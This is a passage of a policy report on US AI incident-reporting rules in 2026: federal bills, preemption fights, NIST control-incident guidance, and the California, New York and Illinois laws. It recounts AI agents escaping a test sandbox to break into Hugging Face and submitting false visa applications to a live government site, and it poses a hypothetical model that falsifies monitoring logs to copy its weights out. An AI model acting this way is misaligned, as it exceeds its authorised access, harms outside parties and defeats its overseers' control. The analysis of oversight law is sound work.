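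The strength of this argument depends on the rule. A duty to report incidents or hire an auditor would barely slow a company that spends billions of dollars on development. Some safety duties would help the United States in the race. For example, the leading House bill would make large developers set out how they protect their models' weights from theft. The administration has also been willing to help Chinese developers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware. Even so, it is hard to believe that an incident report would threaten America's lead if these sales do not. The China argument is more persuasive against a power to suspend a model, because a developer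 could lose its lead during a suspension of several months.

Industry's main complaint is about the patchwork of state laws. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, pointed to laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He also warned that states could define AI products differently (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 passed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. However, about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects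 from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends mostly on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

A patchwork of state laws is a reason to pass a federal law rather than have none. For frontier safety, the patchwork is also a smaller problem than the number of bills suggests. Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has named three state frontier safety laws that her bill's preemption clause targets, those of California, New York and Illinois, and her office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes them as closely related. The administration has opposed state rules even when they resembled these laws. In February 2026 the White House told a Republican leader in Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier safety bill there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill, by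 the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the state senate.

Schruers also argued that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most, and that some might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. This is a fair worry about AI laws in general, but the main federal proposals exempt almost all small companies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan introduced with the California Republican Jay Obernolte, applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties start at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. It is not entirely clear whether the Act covers a small company that fine-tunes another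 developer's frontier model, because the computing total includes both the original training and later modifications, but a regulator could clarify this. A more serious flaw is that the official in charge could raise the thresholds but never lower them, so if training became more efficient, a dangerous model might need too little computing to be covered.

Another argument is that existing law is sufficient, which is the premise of the administration's March framework. General law handles lies and deliberate hacking well but careless testing poorly (see the previous section). A more basic problem is that agencies can't apply existing law to incidents they don't know about. The country has had "no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong", according to *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from the office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican.

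Finally, some people doubt that the dangers are real. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a careful version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and they oppose drastic restrictions based on speculation about superintelligence. Yet they recommend mandatory reporting of adverse events and protection for whistleblowers, because these help whichever way AI develops. The incidents of 2026 fit that position quite well. They did limited damage, so they are weak evidence for stopping development, but they affected outsiders who had no say in the tests. In a release from Rep. Trahan's office, Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, said that innovation and guardrails "are not opposites" and cited that summer's escape from a test environment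 as a reason for the bill.

These arguments count against a licensing system or a broad power to halt development. They do much less to explain why Congress has not passed a reporting duty, which sceptics and Republicans have also proposed.

### How preemption stalled Congress

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal safety rules to replace them. Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on removing the moratorium, and on 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

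That vote showed that almost no senator would defend stopping the states from regulating AI for a decade with nothing in return. It did not show near-unanimous support for regulating AI. Sen. Blackburn herself does not oppose preemption on principle. A later draft from her office contains a preemption clause, together with a duty of care for chatbot developers, safeguards for children and the repeal of Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post.

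The administration failed to get preemption into a second bill in 2025, and Trump's executive order on state AI laws followed in December. By 2026, supporters of preemption therefore had reason to offer something in exchange for it. Obernolte and Trahan made such an offer on 4 June with a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft combined mandatory audits of the largest developers with a three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but it would still let states regulate how people use AI.

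The exchange failed to win over those who wanted to keep the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group, called preemption a "generational mistake". His group had already run advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that other House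 Democrats rejected the draft within hours. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption clause. They feared that technology companies would use it in court to strike down more state laws than its drafters intended.

Congressional procedure also slowed the draft. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it up (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Eleven bills on matters such as research and education cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July and sent mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In September Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow" at an industry conference, still hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December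 on a recombined bill.

The FRONTIER Act has a narrower preemption clause than the June draft. It would stop states imposing new duties on developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate those who use AI. The freeze in the June draft would have ended after three years, but this clause has no end date. Fiefia said of a three-year freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI", and that objection applies more strongly to a permanent one.

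On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan published an outline of a rewritten bill with "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The rewrite meets most of the states' objections, but industry would not get what it wanted in exchange for accepting federal rules, because developers would still have to follow California's law wherever it was stricter.

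Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued on the same panel as Schruers that if Congress matched the strongest state protections, companies would have a common standard in practice, and courts could resolve any direct conflicts as they already do. This is probably the best answer to the patchwork complaint, but it would require industry to accept the strictest rules in the country, and it would work only until some state adopted stricter ones.

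Disagreement about the safety duties themselves seems to be less of an obstacle. Rep. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told the conference where Obernolte spoke that large developers and safety advocates both already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits.

### What the bills would require

The table compares the proposals. A dash means that a term remains open or unconfirmed.

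| Proposal | Who is covered | Deadline for reporting an incident | Audits | Maximum penalties | Power to stop a model | Effect on state law | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Frontier developers; most duties start at $500 million in annual revenue | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Licensed auditor every six months | $1 million per violation per day | None | Blocks laws on AI development for three years | Never introduced as one bill; divided into separate bills |
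| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, in three tiers by revenue and spending | 72 hours; 24 hours to law enforcement if death or serious injury is imminent | Annual audit for large developers; licensed verifier for very large ones | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Yes, for the Commerce Secretary | Blocks new duties in three areas, with no end date | Introduced 23 July; not enacted; under revision |
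| Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act | — | Wider reporting duty; deadline — | Adds audits of AI systems that help build new models | — | — | Overrides only weaker state laws | Outline published 19 November; full text not released |
| Blackburn's draft | Chatbot developers; companies reporting AI's effects on jobs | — | — | — | — | Contains a preemption clause | Draft |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Developers that the Commerce Secretary designates by their models' capabilities | 7 days; sooner for imminent or ongoing serious harm | None | $2 million per violation per day | None | No general preemption | Introduced 25 June; not enacted |

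The June terms come from the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Trahan's office. LegiScan's bill-tracking page *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the FRONTIER Act. Moran's bill had one sponsor, its Republican author, when LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) recorded its referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

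The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a complete system of regulation. Large developers would publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow it. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also hire a government-licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the framework was good enough, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Commerce Secretary.

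The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and could be renewed based on new findings. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. It could later challenge a final order in court. Wilful violation could bring up to 10 years in prison.

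Developers might like that no federal official, "including the President", could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. A developer could ask a court to block an order that bypassed it. This would make it harder for an official to use safety as a pretext for punishing a company over an embarrassing incident report, but it would not stop an official who gave a different reason, such as the need for an export licence. This limit on officials also gives a president who wants to decide case by case a reason to oppose the bill.

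### How the bills treat incidents and those who report them

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that only one of the FRONTIER Act's four definitions of a "critical safety incident" requires actual harm. The other three cover theft of or tampering with model weights, loss of control of a model, and certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer. The bill does not define loss of control. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face probably qualifies, because the models got past the controls meant to contain them. Anthropic's 20 visa applications probably don't, because the model was doing its assigned task on the wrong form.

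Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) describes misbehaviour in more detail. It would require developers to report models that tried to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access to systems, as well as near-misses that only luck kept from becoming serious. But the bill excludes some behaviour that comes solely from a test designed to produce it. OpenAI could argue that this exclusion covers a hacking test. The better reading is that the test was designed to produce attacks on a practice target, not an escape to a real company.

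Under either bill, the deadline would start when the developer knew or reasonably believed that an incident had happened. If the event in the Medicare case counted as an incident, a deadline of three or seven days would have limited OpenAI's delay in reporting it after detection, but not the delay before detection. OpenAI would also have been required to report to the US Commerce Department, not to the portal's owner.

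The proposals differ most in whom they protect. The June draft would protect employees and contractors. An AI company that punished a worker for lawfully reporting a violation of federal AI law would have to reinstate the worker, if an employee, and pay double the lost wages, plus damages and legal costs. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, has no such clause, but it would let members of the public file confidential reports.

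The FRONTIER Act also gives little protection to a developer that reports on itself. The department would have to limit access to incident reports to staff who need them, but the government could still use a report to penalise the company that filed it. State attorneys general who signed up to receive the reports could sue developers for violating the reporting and transparency rules. A report could also prompt an emergency order against the model. None of this would be retaliation in the sense used here, but a company's lawyers would take these risks into account.

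Moran's bill contains a use limit, which restricts how a report may be used against the party that filed it. Nobody could use the report as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case, or obtain it through discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit demands documents from the other. No federal, state or local government could use the information in the report to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty. Agencies could still use the information to deal with a danger to the public.

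The bill protects only the report itself. If OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in under this bill, Hugging Face could not have quoted the report in a lawsuit, but it could have sued using its own server records. Any plaintiff could also have used what OpenAI published on its website. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to report fully to the Commerce Department but publish nothing, even though the bill is meant to encourage openness.

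The June draft protects the worker who reports, and Moran's bill protects the company. The FRONTIER Act, which had the most bipartisan support, protects neither. A bill in the House Science Committee avoids the problem by making reports voluntary. It would set up a national programme to collect reports of AI flaws, according to House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*.

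### Voters and campaign money

Polls suggest that most Americans want AI rules. In a Gallup survey published in 2025, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% preferred faster development. The Pew Research Center reported the same year that 58% of adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026. In November 2026, an NBC exit poll found that more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

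These figures are less useful to Congress than they appear. The exit poll combined AI with data centres, and a voter angry about electricity bills may have no view on model testing. Legislators also can't tell from general support for rules whether federal law should override California's.

Both sides of that question had campaign money behind them. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate its spending with candidates. It favours a single national framework over a patchwork of state laws, and its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It said it had raised $125 million in 2025. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Carson, the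 critic of the June draft, helps lead that group. These are early figures, not totals for the campaign, but they show that the side that wanted preemption had much more money. That side had still not obtained preemption by December, so money alone does not explain the deadlock.

### What the new Congress can do

Democrats won both chambers in November. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. The new Congress meets in January 2027. Bills that the current Congress has not passed by then will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

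Democrats have large majorities in both chambers, but they cannot make law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoes a bill, Congress can override him only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Democrats would then need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to vote against a president of their own party, who remains in office until January 2029.

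Trump would not necessarily veto a frontier safety bill. In his March framework, he asked Congress for a single national standard, and he might accept some duties on developers in return for broad preemption. Trahan's rewrite would instead leave the strictest state laws in place, so the version that best suits a Democratic House is also the one Trump has most reason to veto. He would sign a bill only if it restored some of the preemption that many Democrats opposed in June.

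Some Republicans are looking for common ground. Moran now co-chairs an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer, and it has more than two dozen members. Congress can also attach rules to a bill that a president doesn't want to veto, such as the annual defence bill. In November the leaders of both parties in the House supported using that bill to restrict chip exports. A short reporting duty would be easier to add this way than the whole FRONTIER Act.

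Democrats first have to agree on who will write the rules. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer remained Democratic leader after a challenge from Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint House-Senate committee. Schumer has not said whether he wants one.

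Congressional investigations don't need the president's signature or Republican votes. Committee majorities can hold hearings and issue subpoenas. Sen. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, joked that these would use so much paper that someone would have to "plant new forests". Democrats and outside groups have signalled that the investigations will cover AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. The published record mostly concerns companies that have already disclosed incidents, so a committee that wants to examine other developers will have to ask them for records.

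States may act sooner. Democrats flipped six governorships, for a total of 30, and won full control of six more state governments. If those states pass their own frontier AI laws, developers will have more reason to want a single federal standard and to reject a federal floor that leaves stricter state laws in force.

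## Whom must a developer tell when its model misbehaves?

On 9 October 2026, the day Anthropic published its account of the visa applications, the Super Intelligence Force said that notification "is not optional" and that AI developers must report such incidents immediately and repair any harm. But Congress had not passed a law requiring such reports, and the state reporting law already in force, California's, covers only the most serious events. As far as the public facts show, American law did not require developers to tell anyone about most of the incidents of 2026.

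### The White House demand

President Trump announced the Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its other senior members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the demand a rare effort by this administration to exert more power over AI companies.

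The Force described reporting as a national security obligation and warned that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reports that the warning also covered late reports and inadequate repairs, but that the Force did not specify any penalties. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays other outlets' coverage, also reports no sanctions and no mechanism for checking compliance.

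None of these accounts identifies a legal basis for the demand, and the Force could not have created one. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes the Force as a group of advisers, and Congress has given it no power to bind companies. The Defense Production Act, the basis of President Biden's revoked reporting rule, might support a duty to report incidents, but there is no public sign that Trump has invoked it for that purpose.

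Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Force, pointed to existing product-liability and corporate-responsibility laws in an interview summarised in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Such laws deal with harm that a product causes or with a company's false claims, and don't make it an offence to tell the Force nothing. But anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement to federal officials can go to prison for up to five years, so a developer that reports takes on a legal risk that a silent one avoids.

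The Justice Department has since set up a task force of its own. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force will coordinate the department's AI cases, act as its main contact with the Force, and develop guidance on prosecutions and on judging companies' compliance measures. This gives the Force a direct route to prosecutors but creates no reporting duty for them to enforce.

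At its first meeting, on 15 October, the Force assigned Michael to design a process for developers to give the government "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Two days later, Clayton cited the visa applications as an example of why the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The Force had already said on 9 October that reporting was not optional.

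Michael told the Force on 12 November that he had made progress on national reporting standards, but none had been published by 4 December. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, the commitments that companies made at the White House on 3 December concern internal teams, auditors and board committees. The Force has 120 days to send Trump its recommendations, so they are due in February 2027.

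By November, the Force was also discussing relief from liability. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes this as relief for the victims of AI-driven attacks. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, presents it as a way to get AI companies themselves to report cybersecurity incidents, and as a retreat from October's threats.

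Until Michael's protocol exists, "immediately" is undefined. The time could be counted from the event, the first software alert, or the moment staff understand what happened. Anthropic detected the visa applications in late September and told the State Department on 8 October, which may be prompt or slow depending on how long the checking took. Under such a standard, an official can call almost any report late, but can't criticise a developer that never reports unless someone else exposes the incident.

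### The voluntary federal practices

On 16 October, a week after the demand, NIST, the NSA and CISA published guidance on what a good report would involve. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision.

Its central term is the control incident, in which an agent compromises its operator's controls through significant actions it wasn't instructed to take. Those controls can be implicit, so an agent that emails strangers can still meet the definition even if the developer never told it not to. The incident doesn't need to affect anyone outside the company. If an agent found an unintended internet connection and a monitor shut the agent down just as it started to use the connection, that would be a near-miss.

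The existing federal definition of a cybersecurity incident is different. It covers events that endanger a computer system or its information without lawful authority, as well as violations of law, security policies or acceptable-use policies. The break-in at Hugging Face was both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident, because an agent left its task and compromised somebody's computers. A thief who steals a model's weights causes only a cybersecurity incident. An agent that makes unauthorised payments through an account it is allowed to use causes a control incident, though possibly not a cybersecurity incident. The guidance lists such payments as an example of a control incident, along with unauthorised contact with outsiders and the movement of physical machinery.

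Hoefer points out that Michael's planned process would be broader than the guidance because it would also cover jailbreaks, in which a user prompts a model to bypass its safeguards. A developer may eventually need two lists of reportable events for the same government.

NIST tells organisations to set their own criteria and severity scores, and leaves severity scoring as a subject for future work. So a developer decides whether an event was serious enough to count as "significant". *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes a similar situation, in which companies decide how, when and what to report.

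The practices are more demanding about records. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out what a developer should keep after an incident:

- the model's weights and intermediate checkpoints (versions saved during training), as far as investigators need them
- the test environment and its network logs
- time-stamped logs, protected from tampering, that allow investigators to reconstruct what the agent did, which tools it used and what reasoning it wrote down
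- actions that the agent attempted and the system refused

People should verify the key facts, and the developer should cross-check them with models from a different family. The cross-check matters because Anthropic had at first relied too heavily on what its models said they believed, and another Claude model might share the same blind spot. Before restarting, the developer should confirm that its improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. It should also write an after-action report and document any remaining risk it has accepted.

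The practices advise developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those whose systems it used only to reach the final target. Developers should meet any legal duties to report, and also volunteer information about control incidents and near-misses to NIST and the NSA. Where appropriate, they should tell the public "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The practices are voluntary and don't say how many days developers have to tell the public.

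The guidance could still matter in court. National Law Review expects it to become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably, which is the usual question in a negligence case. A plaintiff could ask why a developer had deleted logs that three federal agencies recommended keeping. The same article advises companies to have lawyers direct their investigations where appropriate, so that the findings stay privileged and opponents in a lawsuit can't obtain them. This is sensible legal advice, but a company that follows it may share less than the agencies hoped.

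A security executive complains in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's guidance addresses developers and leaves out the organisations their agents enter. He counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party, and puts the likely total above 80. The higher figure is his own, and his company sells security services. His complaint is partly unfair, because the guidance does tell developers to notify victims and share timelines with them, but it gives victims no right to either. He also reports that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. The guidance would have given the breached organisation no right to a faster answer.

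### California, New York and Illinois

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

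The definition has four parts, and an event has to fit only one:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

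A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm counts only if it arises in certain ways, including through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping the control of its developer or user. The fourth part of the definition excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

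The first three parts apply only after somebody has been hurt or a catastrophe has happened. The fourth can apply earlier, but it is narrow. If a model doing ordinary coding work inside a company falsified its own monitoring logs so that it could copy its weights to an outside server, the developer would probably have to report it. If a model instead left a badly sealed sandbox without deceiving anyone and read a hospital's private records, the developer would probably have no duty under SB 53 to report it, even though the hospital would care much more about this event than the first.

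California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below this definition's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. That reading is hard to fault on the public facts, since nobody was injured and the known damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet, but evading a control isn't necessarily the same as deceiving the developer. The problem is the statute, which gave OpenAI no duty to report the incident in its home state. GovAI notes that the company did notify authorities in the European Union.

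A large developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but this penalty does not apply to them. The maximum is small for a company with billions in revenue, which would probably worry more about the lawsuit than the fine.

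Reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state may share them with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual anonymous, aggregated summary of the incidents it has reviewed. That summary should give outsiders their first idea of whether developers are filing any reports.

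No SB 53 incident report appears to have become public by 4 December 2026. Because of the confidentiality rule, developers may have filed several or none. No developer is known to have been penalised for failing to report. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it misled and endangered the public, and the suit cites the Hugging Face attack among other things, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. It is unclear from press accounts whether the state is relying on SB 53. If officials stand by their view of the threshold, they can't easily argue that SB 53 required OpenAI to report the break-in.

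Two other parts of SB 53 could add to what developers must do. A large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, so if it promises there to tell victims within a week, breaking that promise could bring the same penalty. The Office of Emergency Services may also let developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that chose this option but didn't follow the federal document would violate state law. The October practices probably don't qualify, because they set no deadline. If Michael's protocol is strict enough, though, California could make it enforceable even if the federal government left it voluntary.

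New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it to follow California's law closely, including the definition of a critical safety incident, but developers will have 72 hours to report one instead of 15 days. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The shorter deadline will apply only to events serious enough to meet the definition. If New York's officials read the definition as California's do, the deadline would not have made OpenAI tell them about Hugging Face any sooner.

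Illinois's SB 315 is the third of these closely related laws. An event well below California's threshold would probably fall below Illinois's too.

### Listed companies and their investors

Under a 2023 SEC rule, a publicly traded company that suffers a cybersecurity incident must also describe it in a public filing within four business days of judging it material to investors. The company can't unreasonably delay that judgment, but the attorney general can allow a later filing for reasons of national security or public safety.

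The SEC wrote this rule for companies that get hacked. It covers unauthorised events on or through a company's own systems that endanger those systems or the information in them. If a listed developer's agent breaks into a listed hospital chain, the hospital chain may have to file, but the developer may not have to. The developer would have to consider filing if the agent had also compromised the developer's own network, which can happen when an agent escapes from a sandbox. The rule did not apply to OpenAI in July because it was a private company.

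The rule that a listed company can't mislead investors may matter more. A warning that something "could" happen may mislead them if it has already happened. In 2018, Google found a software flaw that had exposed some users' private data. It did not disclose the flaw, and its parent company, Alphabet, kept describing such problems to investors as future risks. A federal appeals court let a shareholder lawsuit over this proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Anthropic has now sold shares to the public, so it faces the same risk. If it knew that its models had entered more outside systems but told investors only that this might happen, shareholders could sue even if no incident-reporting law applied.

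### The visa applications under each regime

Hoefer recounts that Anthropic's model switched to the real visa form when the practice copy failed to load. MeriTalk, citing the New York Times, dated all 20 applications to between May and August 2026, while PJ Media dated most of them to 2025. The discrepancy makes little difference to the reporting duties, most of which start when the misbehaviour is discovered.

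The Force's demand clearly covers the visa applications, since they prompted it. The federal practices probably cover them too, although the agencies published those practices a week after Anthropic's disclosure. The agent left its assigned environment and contacted an outside party without being told to, which is close to one of the guidance's examples. Anthropic could argue that 20 incomplete forms weren't "significant", but the model repeatedly submitted false information to a live government system, and a definition that excluded this would be too narrow to be useful. The episode was probably not a cybersecurity incident in the ordinary sense, because nobody's system was compromised. The State Department might disagree if the submissions violated its rules for using the website.

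SB 53 does not cover the case, because nobody stole the model's weights or got hurt, and nothing public suggests that the model deceived Anthropic to get past its monitoring. New York's law was not yet in force and would probably exclude the case for the same reasons. The SEC's incident rule did not apply either, because Anthropic had not yet sold shares to the public. Even today, the rule would not require disclosure, since the applications did not endanger Anthropic's own systems and an investor would hardly care about 20 forms that the department never processed.

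In the table, a dash means that a term is unconfirmed.

| Regime | Who receives the report | Deadline | Maximum penalty for not reporting | Does it cover the visa applications? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force's demand | The government and those affected | "Immediately" | None stated | Yes, but without legal force |
| Federal key practices | Those affected; NIST and the NSA; the public where appropriate | None fixed | None | Probably, but they are voluntary |
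| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services; police or another authority in an emergency | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation, for large developers | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Probably not |
| Illinois's SB 315 | — | — | — | Probably not |
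| SEC incident rule | Investors, in a public filing | Four business days after the company judges the incident material | SEC penalties | No |

If a model enters someone else's system, none of the binding rules in the table requires its developer to tell the system's owner. State data-breach laws don't either. They generally require the organisation that holds personal data to warn people when an intruder takes it, but they put no duty on the intruder, presumably because legislators expected intruders to be criminals who would never comply. Traffic law is a better model for an accident caused by an identifiable company, since a driver who hits a parked car generally has to find the owner or leave a note.

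Anthropic told the State Department about the applications though no such rule required it to. If it had said nothing, the department would have had 20 incomplete forms and probably no reason to connect them with an AI model.

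## What happened to the companies after they disclosed?

As of 4 December 2026, the harshest official response to the incidents was California's lawsuit against OpenAI. The FTC had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic and testimony from Anthropic executives. It does not appear to have sued or fined either company, and no federal criminal charge over the incidents has become public. On the available evidence, none of these responses is clearly retaliation, but they still make disclosure more burdensome. The FTC has said too little about including an outside evaluator in its investigation for anyone to judge that step.

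### Early responses from Congress and the states

In late 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to China had used Claude to automate about thirty attempted break-ins, some of them successful. Astera's *В Конгресс США пригласили главу Anthropic из-за кибератаки с использованием ИИ* reports that the House Homeland Security Committee then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify on 17 December. The disclosure plainly prompted the request, but an invitation to a hearing is a very light burden. The committee also invited the heads of Google Cloud and of Quantum Xchange, an encryption company, which suggests that it wanted expertise as much as an account of Anthropic's conduct.

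The reaction in the summer of 2026 was angrier. In early August, OpenAI told a security conference in Las Vegas how it had repeatedly lost control of its models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by then, two weeks of revelations from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and British government researchers had led lawmakers from both parties and state law enforcement officials to call for more scrutiny and regulation. These calls are criticism, which doesn't count as an adverse act.

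On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general, all Republicans, wrote to Sam Altman about the Hugging Face break-in (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of material, including records of any earlier intrusion by its models, and warned that a court could penalise it if it did not. They demanded that OpenAI not punish employees for whistleblowing. They also asked it to "immediately cease and desist" from internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking, until it could show that it ran them responsibly.

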